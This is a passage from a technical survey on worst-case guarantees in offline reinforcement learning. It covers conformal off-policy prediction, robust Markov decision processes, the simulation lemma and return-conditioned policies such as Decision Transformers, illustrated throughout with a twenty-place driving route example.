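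An analyst can get a guarantee for the dataset in hand by collecting more records. *Probably Approximately Correct Guarantees for Data-Driven Reachability Analysis* (2026) explains how to calculate the number needed from the Beta distribution. To be 95% confident that the lowest recorded return has at least 95% coverage, the analyst needs 59 trips instead of 19.

Coverage can also be conditional on the starting state. *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (2019) distinguishes coverage averaged over inputs (marginal coverage) from coverage at every input value. If a tenth of trips take place in fog, a bound with 90% marginal coverage could hold on every clear trip and fail on every foggy one. Calibrating separately on foggy trips would fix this, but each group then needs about $1/\alpha$ trajectories of its own. If nobody else has shared a patient's exact combination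 of readings, there are no matching records to calibrate on, so any bound for that patient in particular depends on assumptions about who is similar.

### When the next run follows a different policy

Exchangeability fails when the behaviour policy produced the records and the target policy will produce the next outcome. The 2024 blog post *Loving, hating, and sometimes misinterpreting conformal prediction for medical decisions* warns that there is no "knowledge-free" way around such violations. Off-policy methods use knowledge of how the two policies choose their actions.

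Foffano and colleagues reweight the scores. In place of equal shares, each calibration score gets the share

$$p_i = \frac{w_i}{w_1 + \dots + w_n + w_{n+1}},$$

and the infinite score gets the share for $w_{n+1}$. Here $w$ is the average importance weight of all trajectories with the same starting state and the same return. If the analyst knows these averages, coverage is at least $1-\alpha$ for any number of records. They depend on the environment, however, so the analyst usually has to estimate them even when both policies are known. Coverage can then fall short by up to half the average absolute error in the weights.

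That error can be large. When drivers toss a coin to choose between two equally dangerous manoeuvres, both policies have the same distribution of returns, so the correct weight is 1 for every trip. But 10,000 training trips will almost certainly include no completed trip that matches the target policy at all twenty places. The estimated weight for a completed trip is then 0, and this error alone lowers a 90% guarantee to 49% or less.

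Foffano and colleagues tested their method on a simulated shop that decides each day how many items to order. The behaviour policy acted at random 40% of the time, and the target policies did so between 15% and 65% of the time. With 20 decisions, a standard symmetric score kept the target coverage of 90% for every target policy, but its intervals widened as the target policy differed more from the behaviour policy. Calibrating the two ends of the interval separately gave better coverage with shorter intervals. With 40 decisions, a comparison method that combined importance sampling with resampling kept its coverage only when the two policies were nearly the same. The conformal methods did better, though their theoretical guarantee included a term for the error in the weights.

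Very large weights can also make a bound useless, because the interval becomes unbounded if the infinite score's share exceeds $\alpha$, however many records there are. *Conformal Off-Policy Prediction for Multi-Agent Systems* (Kuipers, Tumu and colleagues, 2024) reports unbounded regions in up to 6.6% of test cases in a simulation of three agents moving between landmarks. The paper's method predicts whole paths, including the actions of the agent whose policy changes, so it can compute the weights directly from known action probabilities. It then has to search for the largest weight among the plausible paths, and coverage can fall short if the search misses it.

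In a car-racing simulator, Kuipers and colleagues predicted the positions of three cars four time steps ahead, aiming for 95% coverage. Their method achieved 94.8% to 95.5%, compared with 93.0% to 94.3% for conformal prediction without correction. The small gap suggests that this was an easy test, because changing the policy had little effect over so few steps.

### Selecting records that resemble the target policy

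Zhang and colleagues select records instead of reweighting them all. Simply drawing an action from the target policy at each recorded decision, and keeping the record if the two actions match, would give the wrong mixture of actions. Suppose that 20% of recorded drivers went slowly, but half would under the target policy. Matching keeps half of each group, so 20% of the selected trips are slow instead of 50%.

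The method draws actions from a pseudo-policy, which chooses each action with probability proportional to the target policy's probability divided by the behaviour policy's. In this example, the pseudo-policy goes slowly 80% of the time, so the method keeps 80% of the slow trips and 20% of the fast ones. Each group makes up 16% of all trips, so half of the selected trips are slow. The method then uses weights to correct for starting states that the selection has made too common or too rare.

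When the behaviour policy is known, as in a randomised experiment, this method guarantees the target coverage for any sample size. When the analyst has to estimate the policy, the guarantee holds only as the sample size grows without limit, and only if the estimates converge to the true policy. Both guarantees hold even if the outcome model is wrong.

Zhang and colleagues applied four versions of the method to data from a short-video app's experiment, which involved two million daily active users and tested a pop-up recommending the search function. Coverage was between 89.6% and 91.0%, against a target of 90%. This is good evidence that the method works for a single decision with a known behaviour policy, but it does not test long sequences. In simulations with up to five decisions, coverage was generally on target, although the number of usable records fell exponentially with the number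 of decisions. In the driving example, the pseudo-policy keeps 32% of records for one decision. If the same choice arose at 20 places, the pseudo-policy would keep about one completed trip in eight billion.

### Returns that the records cut short

Some processes, such as treatment for a chronic illness, continue after the records end, so nobody has observed a complete return. Gan, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Prediction Beyond the Horizon*, fill in the missing part with a model. They first learn the distribution of returns from each state, using quantile temporal-difference learning in most of their tests. For each calibration state, they add up the next $k$ recorded rewards and then add a random draw from the learned distribution for everything after that:

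$$\tilde G = r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \dots + \gamma^{k-1} r_{k-1} + \gamma^k\,\tilde G(s_k).$$

They sample these pseudo-returns with probabilities proportional to importance weights, compute a conformal interval, repeat the process many times and combine the intervals. Each weight covers only $k$ decisions, which avoids the curse of horizon but makes the result depend on the model. The guarantee is asymptotic, and even with unlimited calibration data coverage can fall short by the error in the weights plus

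$$\sqrt{2L\gamma^k W},$$

where $W$ is the expected distance between the learned and true distributions of returns, and $L$ is an upper limit on the density of the true one. Five recorded steps reduce this second term by 43% when $\gamma = 0.8$, but by less than 3% when $\gamma = 0.99$.

In a test with two states and $\gamma = 0.8$, the target coverage was 90%. Coverage rose from 87% with one recorded step to 94% with eight, while the intervals grew by about a fifth. Two or three steps gave 90% to 92%. Intervals taken directly from the learned quantiles had coverage below 90%. Gan and colleagues also report that their method had better coverage and shorter intervals than Foffano and colleagues' method at a horizon of 20. The policies in these tests differed only slightly, and the researchers used long simulated runs to tune how they combined the intervals, which an analyst with only fixed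 records couldn't do.

For worst cases, the main danger is that the learned distribution's tail leaves out disasters. On the route, the model with ten quantiles predicted a return of 20 from every place. If the analyst used three recorded steps and this model for the rest, only 3% of the pseudo-returns from the start would contain a crash. A 90% lower bound would then be 20, but the actual return would fall below it 18.2% of the time. The theorem requires returns with a continuous distribution, so it gives no guarantee here or in other problems where returns are mostly "fine" or "disaster".

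In *Prediction Intervals for Individual Treatment Effects in a Multiple Decision Point Framework*, Bose and Dempsey (2025) address a related problem, the effect of treatment on one person at many points in time. The minimum coverage they guarantee for their intervals falls as the data depart further from exchangeability. They applied the method to the Intern Health Study, a mobile-health trial.

### How bad the misses are

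The main objection to prediction intervals as worst-case estimates is that coverage measures how often outcomes fall outside the interval, but not how far outside they fall. The bound of 20 on the route, like VaR, would stay the same however bad a crash was. *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (Hullman, Wu and colleagues, 2025) raises a wider version of this problem, calling the relationship between coverage guarantees and decision-makers' goals "murky". A doctor choosing a treatment needs to know what happens in the 10% of cases outside the interval, which a 90% guarantee doesn't describe.

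One reply is to control a loss that reflects severity. *Conformal Risk Control* (2022) replaces the probability of a miss with the average of a loss that the analyst chooses. Suppose the analyst wants the highest bound $z$ for which the next return will fall short of $z$ by no more than 5 on average. With five recorded trips and a lowest possible return of −100, the condition is

$$\frac{1}{6}\left[\sum_{i=1}^{5}\max(z-G_i,0) + (z+100)\right] \le 5.$$

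The last term is the largest possible shortfall on the next trip, and it serves the same purpose as the infinite score. After five crash-free trips, the bound is −70 instead of 20. If a crash meant a loss of a million, the bound would be −999,970. The guarantee again holds on average over datasets. The mean shortfall on this road is 3.5 overall, but 5.5 after five crash-free trips. Risk-controlling prediction sets, which *Uncertainty Quantification and Data Efficiency in AI* (2025) reviews, address this by using an upper confidence bound on the average loss.

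The loss must never increase as the bound becomes more cautious. *Conformal Risk Control* shows that without this condition, the average loss can come arbitrarily close to its maximum. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) relaxes the condition for stable procedures, whose results change little when the analyst leaves out one record.

The average loss can be low even when a rare loss is catastrophic. *Conformal Risk Training* (2025) therefore extends the approach to CVaR, but it still requires exchangeable records and a loss that never increases as caution increases. *Quantile Risk Control* (2022) bounds the whole distribution of losses and derives limits on VaR and CVaR from it. According to *Occupancy-based Quantile Risk Control* (2026), deriving limits this way tends to overestimate the risk, and later methods give tighter limits.

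People can also keep the prediction interval and change how they use it. *Optimal Decision-Making Based on Prediction Sets* (2026) derives a decision rule that weighs the worst loss inside the interval against a penalty for possible losses outside it. In tests on medical diagnosis and other safety-critical decisions, the resulting method made fewer critical mistakes than the alternatives. Setting the penalty requires an estimate of how bad an outcome outside the interval could be, which people cannot get from five crash-free trips on the route.

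## The worst among the models that fit the data

In the route example, the mean return under the worst plausible model was −34.7 when the chance of a crash could be as high as 3% at each place, but the analyst chose that 3% limit. Deriving the limit from the records requires a rule for which models are plausible and a way to find the worst one when there are too many to check individually.

### The robust Bellman equation

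A robust Markov decision process replaces each transition probability $T(s'\mid s,a)$ with a set $\mathcal{P}_{s,a}$ of probability distributions over next states. An imaginary opponent picks one distribution from each set so as to make the return as low as possible. For a target policy $\pi$, the value of a state is then

$$V(s) = \sum_a \pi(a\mid s)\,\min_{p\,\in\,\mathcal{P}_{s,a}} \sum_{s'} p(s')\big[r(s,a,s') + \gamma V(s')\big].$$

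The minimum is the only difference from the ordinary Bellman equation. It guards against lack of knowledge about the model. The sum over next states still averages over random outcomes, although some methods also look at the tail of those outcomes. To search for a good policy instead of evaluating a given one, the analyst replaces the average over actions with a maximum.

On the route with $k$ places still ahead, the equation becomes

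$$V_k = \min_{0\le p\le 0.03}\big[-100\,p + (1-p)\,V_{k-1}\big], \qquad V_0 = 20.$$

The opponent picks 3% every time. The value is 16.4 with one place left, 12.9 with two and −34.7 at the start.

*Robust Markov Decision Process* (2018) traces this approach back to work by Satia and Lave in 1973. Two later papers, both published in journals in 2005, made it practical. Iyengar (2002), in *Robust dynamic programming*, proved that the main results of dynamic programming still hold if the sets are rectangular, meaning that the opponent's choice for one state and action does not restrict its choices for the others. Nilim and El Ghaoui (2003), in *Robustness in Markov Decision Problems with Uncertain Transition Matrices*, measured the distance between models by Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence and showed that the robust calculation then has the same worst-case complexity as the ordinary one.

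### Letting the records set the size

KL divergence suits this purpose because it measures how well a model explains the data. Suppose the records contain $n$ uses of an action in some state, and $\hat p$ gives the share of times that each next state followed. The records are then

$$e^{-n\,\mathrm{KL}(\hat p\,\|\,p)}$$

times as likely under a model $p$ as under $\hat p$ itself. The analyst can keep every $p$ for which this factor is at least 1/20. If a place has five recorded passes and no crash, the factor is $(1-p)^5$, where $p$ is the crash chance, and the set contains every crash chance up to 45.1%. After 100 crash-free passes, the limit falls to 2.95%. When more than two next states are possible, a 95% guarantee requires a different cut-off.

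The order of the two distributions matters. $\mathrm{KL}(\hat p\,\|\,p)$ stays finite when $p$ includes a crash that nobody has recorded, but $\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,\hat p)$ becomes infinite, so a set built with the second can only reweight recorded outcomes and, like CVaR, can't account for unrecorded ones.

Wiesemann, Kuhn and Rustem (2013), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, use such sets to guarantee a lower bound on a policy's true mean. From a history of observations, they construct a confidence region that contains the unknown probabilities with a chosen probability, such as 95%, and then find the policy with the best worst-case mean over that region. If the region contains the true model, a policy's true mean cannot be lower than its worst-case mean. This holds for every policy at once because the region does not depend on the policy, so the guarantee still holds after a search for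 the best policy and protects against the winner's curse. *Distributionally Robust Markov Decision Processes* uses nested sets, each with its own confidence level, instead of a single set.

A Bayesian analyst starts with a prior, a probability distribution over models, and updates it with the records to get a posterior. A credible region is a set that contains, say, 95% of the posterior probability. The prior can have a large effect when the sequence is long. Suppose the analyst treats every crash chance between 0 and 100% as equally likely at each place, independently of the other places. This prior implies that only about one trip in a million will succeed, even though it looks neutral. After five crash-free trips, this analyst would still put the chance of a crash on the next trip at 95%. An analyst who instead treats every crash chance for the whole trip as equally likely would be 95%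 sure, from the same records, that the trip's crash chance is below 39.3%.

The percentile criterion, which Erick Delage and Shie Mannor studied in 2010, uses the posterior directly. For a small probability $\delta$, it is the highest value that the policy's mean return reaches under at least a share $1-\delta$ of the plausible models:

$$\max\big\{\,y : P_{M\sim\text{posterior}}\big(E_M[G]\ge y\big)\ge 1-\delta\,\big\}.$$

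This criterion is VaR applied to lack of knowledge instead of chance. At $\delta = 5\%$, its value on the route is −98.8 with the flat prior for each place and −27.2 with the flat prior for the whole trip. The worst mean over a 95% credible region is never higher than this criterion, so analysts often compute that mean as a cautious substitute.

### How small errors grow

A model can be almost right at every step and still give a badly wrong value for a long sequence. A result known as the simulation lemma limits how wrong. Take two models with the same rewards, each between 0 and 1, and suppose that in every state the probabilities they assign to any event at the next step differ by at most $\varepsilon$. The value of any state is at most $1/(1-\gamma)$, so an error in one transition changes the expected future by at most $\gamma\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)$. The same error can recur at every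 step, and the effective number of steps is again $1/(1-\gamma)$. Multiplying the two gives

$$|V_M - V_{\hat M}| \le \frac{\gamma\,\varepsilon}{(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

The error can therefore grow with the square of the effective horizon. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and $\varepsilon = 1\%$, the limit on the error is 99, almost as large as the largest possible return of 100.

The lemma is close to exact for small errors. Suppose one model gives a reward of 1 at every step, and the other has a 0.1% chance per step of moving to a state with no further reward. The value drops by 9.0, from 100 to 91.0, while the lemma's bound on the drop is 9.9. With a 1% chance per step, the value drops to about 50.

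The square appears because there are many steps, and a mistake at any one of them can eliminate many later rewards. On the route, the whole reward comes at the end and the return has a range of 120, so an error of one percentage point at each of the 20 places changes the mean by at most $20\times 0.01\times 120 = 24$. Raising the crash chance at each place from zero to 1% lowers the mean by 21.9.

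The lemma also roughly indicates how much data a long horizon requires. If the effective horizon doubles, $\varepsilon$ must be about four times smaller to keep the same accuracy. Errors in estimated probabilities shrink with the square root of the number of records, so the analyst needs about 16 times as many. Sharper arguments reduce this to a factor of 8 for ordinary means, as in the simulator bounds that grow as $H^3$.

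Bounds of this type are often too loose to use as estimates. Hossain, Basher and colleagues (2026), in *When Policies Cannot Be Retrained*, derive a similar bound for changes to the policy instead of the model. Its penalty has a coefficient of 19,800 at $\gamma = 0.99$, and they use the bound only as a qualitative guide.

### Twenty worst places at once

Rectangularity lets the opponent choose the worst distribution in every state at once. Five crash-free passes through a place are consistent with a crash chance there of up to 45.1%. If all twenty places on the route are that dangerous, the vehicle completes the trip with probability $0.549^{20}$, or about one in 160,000, and the lower bound on the mean return is −100.0.

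A road like that would almost never have produced the records, which contain 100 passes without a crash. If $p_i$ is the crash chance at place $i$, the probability of such a record is

$$\prod_{i=1}^{20}(1-p_i)^5 = \big(\text{chance of completing a trip}\big)^5.$$

Keeping only the roads for which this probability is at least 5% gives the same figures as before, a crash chance of at most 45.1% per trip and a lower bound of −34.1 on the mean. Under the joint limit, the opponent can give one place a 45% crash chance and make the rest safe, or give every place a crash chance of about 3%, but it cannot give every place a 45% crash chance.

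The rectangular set needs twenty times as much data to reach the same answer. After 100 crash-free trips, the limit at each place is 2.95%, and twenty such places give a crash chance of 45.1% per trip.

The gap narrows with more data. With 10,000 recorded trips and a 1% crash rate at each place, an analyst might bound the crash rate at each place with 99.75% confidence, so that all twenty bounds hold together with 95% confidence. The worst road within those bounds has a crash chance of about 23% per trip and a mean return of −7.5. Counting crashes over whole trips instead gives a crash chance of 18.8% and a mean return of −2.6.

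Rectangular sets also ignore causes that places share. If worn brakes made every bend dangerous, safe passes at nineteen bends would be evidence about the twentieth, just as one test result can be evidence about several stages of a patient's illness. A rectangular model lets the opponent choose how dangerous the twentieth bend is without regard to the other nineteen.

Analysts use rectangular sets anyway because they can compute with them. The opponent's best choice in each state depends only on the values of the next states, so one backward pass solves a problem with a fixed number of steps. *Fast Bellman Updates for Robust MDPs* (Ho, Petrik and Wiesemann, 2018) gives exact algorithms whose running time per update is nearly proportional to the size of the problem. Under a joint limit, making one state more dangerous leaves less room to do the same in others, so the opponent has to plan for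 the entire model at once. Wiesemann, Kuhn and Rustem proved that finding the best robust policy is then NP-hard in general, so no known algorithm is fast in every case.

*Tractable Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, Si and Wang, 2024) shows that if the rewards can take any form, the only tractable sets of models are rectangular ones, where the opponent chooses separately for each state or for each pair of state and action. The route avoids this restriction only because its return depends solely on the chance of completing the trip.

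Replacing a joint set with a rectangular set that contains it keeps the lower bound valid, because adding models cannot raise the minimum. But the bound may become too low to be useful.

### Taking a percentile at each step

Lobo, Zick and colleagues (2024), in *Percentile Criterion Optimization in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, found that credible regions also lead to excess caution because they have to contain the whole list of transition probabilities, even though a policy's value depends on only one weighted sum of them.

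In an example from Lobo and colleagues, a single action leads to one of three outcomes, with rewards of 0.25, 0.25 and −1. The analyst starts with a flat prior and has records in which each good outcome occurs nine times and the bad one never does. With $\delta = 20\%$, the worst model in the credible region gives the bad outcome a probability of 18%, for a mean reward of 0.025. But the mean depends only on the probability of the bad outcome, and under the posterior there is an 80% chance that this probability is below 7.7%. The percentile criterion is therefore about 0.15 (they give 0.17), several times the credible region's 0.025.

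Their method avoids building a region. It draws many models from the posterior and works backwards through the states. For each state and action, it computes the expected value of the next step under every sampled model, and keeps the $\alpha$-quantile of the results:

$$V(s) = \max_a \mathrm{VaR}_\alpha\Big[\sum_{s'} \tilde p(s'\mid s,a)\,\big(r(s,a,s')+\gamma V(s')\big)\Big],$$

where $\tilde p$ is random because the model is uncertain. Setting $\alpha$ to $\delta$ divided by the number of states makes the result a lower bound on the percentile criterion. The probability in this guarantee is conditional on the records, so it also covers a policy chosen from them, provided the prior is right.

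Lobo and colleagues prove that, with plentiful data, a credible region is larger in at least one direction than the set their method implicitly uses. The factor by which it is larger grows with the square root of the number of states. At a level of 5%, this factor is about 1.9 for five states and 5.0 for fifty.

They tested the method on three simulated problems: swimming up a river (5 states), managing an inventory (30 states) and controlling a pest population (50 states, in two versions). They trained policies on models drawn from the posterior, then computed the 5th percentile of the mean return over a separate set of models from the same posterior. One comparison was a "soft-robust" method, which optimises the average over models and has no worst-case guarantee.

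| Problem | Percentile at each step | Best credible-region method | Soft-robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| River | 68.5 | 67.9 | 61.8 |
| Inventory | 458.0 | 454.1 | 460.6 |
| Pests, small version | −3,102 | −5,290 | −3,647 |
| Pests, larger version | −4,577 | −5,408 | −6,933 |

The new method clearly beat the credible regions on pest control, the problem with the most states, but the difference on the river was within the margin of error. With less caution required ($\delta = 30\%$), the soft-robust method did better on the river and on the larger pest problem. Two methods based on Hoeffding's inequality, a general-purpose confidence bound, scored zero on the inventory problem. All these tests drew their models from the analyst's posterior, so they measure how well each method handles a given belief, not whether the belief matches reality.

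Lobo and colleagues say the method's main limitation is that it still takes the percentile separately in each state. The method would help little on the route, where only one thing can go wrong at each place and the problem comes from combining twenty places.

### How many records a robust policy needs

Shi and Chi (2024), in *Distributionally Robust Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning with Near-Optimal Sample Complexity*, study how much data it takes to find a policy with a good worst-case mean. Their set contains every model within a KL divergence of $\sigma$ from the environment that produced the records. The analyst chooses $\sigma$ to allow for changes in the environment after the recording, so more data do not shrink the set. If the true chance of a crash is 1% at each place on the route, $\sigma = 0.013$ lets the opponent raise it to 3%.

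Scarce data are a separate problem. Shi and Chi's algorithm estimates the recorded environment from the data, solves the robust Bellman equation around that estimate, and subtracts a penalty wherever the records are thin. For $S$ states, a horizon of $H$ and rewards between 0 and 1, it comes within $\varepsilon$ of the best robust policy with a number of recorded steps proportional, apart from logarithmic factors, to

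$$\frac{S\,C\,H^5}{P_{\min}\,\sigma^2\,\varepsilon^2}.$$

The factor $C$ is a version of the earlier data-support factor that accounts for the states and actions the best robust policy would reach under any model in the set. The records can omit states and actions that this policy never reaches. The earlier methods that Shi and Chi compare with theirs required data on every state and action, and some also required an amount of data that grew exponentially with the effective horizon.

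$P_{\min}$ is the smallest non-zero probability of any transition that the best robust policy can encounter in the recorded environment. If one of those transitions has a probability of one in a thousand, this factor alone multiplies the data requirement by a thousand. The divergence in this set is measured from the altered model to the recorded one, so the opponent can make a recorded type of crash more likely but cannot add a new type. An analyst therefore needs enough records to include the rare transitions.

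No method can improve much on this upper bound when the set is large. For $\sigma$ around $\log(1/P_{\min})$, Shi and Chi prove a lower bound of the same form, with $H^3$ in place of $H^5$. For $\sigma$ below about $1/H$, their lower bound is $SCH^4/\varepsilon^2$, which does not grow as $\sigma$ shrinks. The upper bound does grow, because it has $\sigma^2$ in its denominator, even though the problem approaches an ordinary, non-robust one. The true requirement for small sets is probably much lower than the upper bound.

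### Learned models as the set

These guarantees depend on counting states, which is impossible when the state is a list of continuous sensor readings. In that case, researchers usually train several neural networks on the same records, each from a different random starting point, and treat this ensemble as the set of plausible models. The networks' predictions tend to be similar where data are plentiful and to differ where the networks have to extrapolate.

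*Robust Regularized Policy Iteration under Transition Uncertainty* (Lin, Fu and colleagues, 2026) uses an ensemble of networks in a robust Bellman equation. For each state and action, the algorithm evaluates the next step under every network and keeps the lowest value. It then moves the policy towards better actions, with a penalty for straying too far from the previous version. Lin, Fu and colleagues prove that, if the calculations are exact, no round lowers the worst-case mean.

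The researchers tested the algorithm on 18 datasets from D4RL, a public collection of recordings from simulated robots, where a random policy scores 0 and an expert scores 100. The algorithm averaged 89.1. A method based on the percentile criterion averaged 88.2, and the algorithm beat it on 11 of the 18 datasets. Two older methods that also used pessimistic learned models averaged 65.1 and 68.0. When the researchers picked a network at random instead of the worst one, scores fell by 1% to 72%, with a median of about 10%, and results varied more on every dataset.

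The comparison with random networks is good evidence that planning for the worst network produces better policies. But the scores are average returns in the original simulator, and the study did not check whether the worst-case values were true lower bounds. An ensemble is not guaranteed to include a network that matches the real environment. Networks trained on five crash-free trips would probably all predict that crashes never happen, so even the worst of them would give a return of 20.

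*Policy-Driven World Model Adaptation for Robust Offline Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) instead uses a joint set, which contains every model whose KL divergence from the best-fitting one, averaged over all the recorded states and actions, is at most $\epsilon$. On the route after five crash-free trips, $\epsilon = 0.03$ gives the joint limit of 45.1% per trip, because the opponent must share one budget among the twenty places.

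The drawback is that no simple recursion finds the worst model. Chen and colleagues train the policy and an adversarial model together by gradient steps, and each policy update accounts for how the model will change in response. This kind of training is guaranteed only to reach a solution that is best among nearby ones. If a much worse model lies further away in the set, the reported worst case will be too mild.

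They report that their method performed best overall among those compared on twelve D4RL tasks with added noise and three simulated fusion-reactor control tasks. Without noise, it performed about as well as the leading methods. They also prove a limit on how far the learned policy can fall short of any other, but this limit contains the same factor of $1/(1-\gamma)^2$ as the simulation lemma. At $\gamma = 0.99$, even with perfect data support and unlimited records, the limit is below the largest possible return only if $\epsilon$ is under 0.000025.

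### States and actions missing from the records

If no recorded driver ever braked hard on a certain bend, the records fit both a model in which hard braking there never causes a crash and one in which it always does. The analyst can fill this gap with an assumption about what happens in similar situations, or can assume the worst.

*Towards Min Max Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, by Fonteneau, Murphy and colleagues, assumes that the environment is deterministic and smooth. If the same action is taken in two states a distance $d$ apart, the rewards differ by at most $L_r d$ and the next states by at most $L_f d$. The analyst must know $L_r$ and $L_f$, and each action must appear at least once in the data, though not in every state.

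The method computes a lower bound for a sequence of $H$ actions fixed in advance:

1. For each action in the sequence, it takes a recorded step that used the same action. These steps form a broken trajectory, because each one usually starts some distance from where the previous one ended.
2. It adds up the recorded rewards.
3. It subtracts a penalty for every gap. If $d_t$ is the size of the gap before step $t$, the bound is

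$$\sum_{t=0}^{H-1}\big[r_t - L_{H-t}\,d_t\big], \qquad L_N = L_r\big(1 + L_f + \dots + L_f^{N-1}\big).$$

4. It searches all broken trajectories for the one with the highest bound. A shortest-path algorithm does this in time proportional to the horizon and to the square of the number of recorded steps.

The penalty is larger for early gaps, because a small displacement has more time to grow. With $L_r = 1$ and 20 decisions, a gap of 0.01 at the start lowers the bound by 0.2 if $L_f = 1$, but by about 66 if $L_f = 1.5$. When small differences grow over time, the bound falls exponentially with the horizon unless the recorded steps fit together almost perfectly.

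Fonteneau and colleagues tested their method on a simulated robot that had to get past a puddle with heavily negative rewards. With data from the whole area, the robot went around the puddle under both their method and a standard one. They then deleted the records with those rewards. Under the standard method, which treated the missing area as similar to its surroundings, the robot drove straight through the puddle. Under their method, it still went around. The method's lower bound on the return was valid but, by their own account, rather conservative.

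The main weakness is the smoothness constants, because two recorded steps can prove that a constant is too small, but no finite set of records can prove that it is large enough. Crashes also fit the smoothness assumption poorly, since a few centimetres can separate a near miss from a collision. A constant large enough to allow for this would make the penalty enormous.

*Worst-Case Offline Reinforcement Learning with Arbitrary Data Support* (Miyaguchi, 2024) makes no smoothness assumption and estimates a different quantity, the worst-case policy value, which is the lowest mean return among all environments that would produce the same distribution of data.

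With rewards between 0 and 1, this minimum equals the policy's mean return in a truncated environment, where any state-action pair outside the data support earns nothing and ends all further reward. If the policy stays within the data support, the minimum equals its ordinary mean return. Otherwise, it is a lower bound on that return.

For example, suppose that at the tenth place the target policy has a 10% chance of using a manoeuvre that no recorded driver would use. After a shift of the reward scale, every such attempt counts as a crash with a return of −100 in the truncated environment. The vehicle completes the trip with probability $0.9\times 0.818 = 0.736$, and the worst-case value is −11.7. If the manoeuvre were as safe as the usual one, the mean would be −1.9. A policy that always used the manoeuvre would have a worst-case value of −100.

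Using the new quantity, Miyaguchi proves a guarantee with no condition on data support. The number of recorded steps needed to find a policy within $\varepsilon$ of the best worst-case value grows as $1/\varepsilon^2$, provided the model class can represent the relevant functions. Under similarly weak assumptions, the earlier bound for the ordinary mean grew as $1/\varepsilon^6$ and still required the data to support the best policy. Halving the error therefore takes 4 times as much data under the new bound, compared with 64 times under the earlier one.

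An analyst with finite records still cannot always tell which actions are supported. If recorded drivers used a manoeuvre once in a million trips, it counts as supported, and the worst-case value includes its true consequences, but a log of 10,000 trips would almost certainly contain no example of it. The guarantee covers this case too, but it requires more data as the supported actions become rarer.

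## Unknown randomness: telling chance from lack of data

Suppose a hospital archive contains one patient with an unusual combination of readings, who took a drug and recovered. Such patients may always recover on the drug, or this one may have been lucky, and one record isn't enough to tell which. Even if only one in twenty such patients recovered, a single record would have a 5% chance of being a recovery, so the 95% upper confidence limit on the chance of failure is 95%.

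Two different outcomes from the same state and action prove that something varied, either by chance or from an unrecorded cause, but identical outcomes don't prove that nothing varies. When states consist of continuous measurements, hardly any state occurs twice, so a flexible enough model can treat every outcome as fixed in advance. Suppose there are records of 10,000 trips on the route, each with its exact starting time, and 1,820 of them ended in a crash. In one model, every vehicle has a 1% chance of crashing at each place. In another, the vehicles that started at those 1,820 times were bound to crash and all the others were bound to arrive. The second model fits the records perfectly but can't predict the outcome of a trip that starts at a new time.

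To prefer the first model, the analyst has to assume that similar trips carry similar risks. Under that assumption, a mix of good and bad outcomes among similar trips is evidence of chance. Some popular methods never compare the outcomes of similar trips, and they attribute lucky outcomes to good decisions.

### Copying lucky trajectories

Suppose action A always returns 10, and action B returns 20 or −30 with equal probability. B's mean return is −5, so A is better both on average and in the worst case.

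A return-conditioned model learns to predict which action the recorded decision-makers took, given the state and the return that followed. To use it, someone enters a high target return and takes the action the model predicts. The best-known example is the Decision Transformer, which uses the same kind of neural network as language models. With enough data, such a model learns the probability

$$P(a\mid s,\,G=g) = \frac{\mu(a\mid s)\,P(G=g\mid s,a)}{\sum_{a'}\mu(a'\mid s)\,P(G=g\mid s,a')},$$

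where $\mu$ is the behaviour policy and $g$ the target. For a target of 20, action A has probability zero, because it never returned 20. The model therefore always picks B. Anyone who took the target as a forecast would expect 20 from a policy that returns −30 half the time.

In *You Can't Count on Luck*, Paster, McIlraith and Ba (2022) describe this fault and show that more data doesn't fix it. In their gambling example, a safe action always returns 1, and one of two gambles returns 1 or −6 with equal probability. The recorded players chose among the three actions at random. Of the trajectories that returned 1, two-thirds used the safe action and one-third used this gamble. A model given a target return of 1 copies those proportions, so its mean return is $\tfrac23\times 1 + \tfrac13\times(-2.5) \approx -0.17$, even though always choosing the safe action would return 1.

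They also prove that a model of this type can reliably reach a target if and only if, once the actions are known, learning that a trajectory reached the target does not change the probabilities of the states along the way. Action B fails this test. Its chance of a good outcome is 50%, but it is 100% among trajectories that returned 20, because selecting trajectories by their return removes the losses from the data.

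Their remedy, called ESPER, groups trajectories by what the decision-maker did and replaces each return with its group's average. One network assigns the groups, and a second predicts the next state from the current state, the action and the group. Training penalises the first network whenever the group improves this prediction, so it learns groups that don't reflect luck. In the example with A and B, the group averages would be 10 and −5, and a target of 10 would lead to A.

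In a simplified version of the puzzle game 2048, where new tiles appear at random, the Decision Transformer won 57% of games and ESPER won 81%. Training the Decision Transformer on all 5 million steps of data instead of 5% of them did not improve it. ESPER needs an accurate model of how states change. It also labels actions by their average return, which doesn't show how bad the worst outcomes can be, so an action C that always returned −5 would get the same label as B.

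*Scalable Decision-Making in Stochastic Environments Through Learned Temporal Abstraction* (Luo, Pettet and colleagues, 2025) identifies a related problem in planners that compress sequences of actions into codes. If the code depends on the return, the same actions get different codes after good and bad luck, and the planner tends to choose the code assigned after good luck. The paper's method assigns codes without using the return, then averages over possible outcomes during planning.

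*Variance-Averse n-Step Offline Reinforcement Learning for Sparse Long-Horizon Environments* (Kang and Kwon, 2026) reports that newer generative policies also copy actions that succeeded by chance. Its method learns a distribution of returns for each action and gives the low end more weight. At one setting of the measure, an action's value is the mean of the worse of two independent returns. For B, this is $\tfrac34\times(-30)+\tfrac14\times 20 = -17.5$, while A stays at 10. The method outperformed strong alternatives across more than 40 simulated tasks. But when the records come from a mixture of good and bad policies, returns also vary because of what each policy did next, so a wide spread doesn't always mean that the environment is random.

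### Putting an opponent in the place of chance

A more cautious approach replaces each recorded return with the return against a hostile opponent. *Adversarially Robust Decision Transformer* (Tang, Marques and colleagues, 2024) presents one such method, ARDT, designed for games and for robots under attack. A Decision Transformer trained on games against weak opponents can learn moves that won only because the opponent blundered. ARDT instead labels each action with its minimax return, which is the return if the opponent replies as harmfully as possible and the agent then responds as well as it can.

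ARDT learns these values by expectile regression, a variant of least squares that penalises errors in one direction more than the other. If $g$ is the estimate and $h$ an observed value, the method minimises

$$E\big[\,|\kappa - \mathbb{1}\{g>h\}|\,(g-h)^2\,\big].$$

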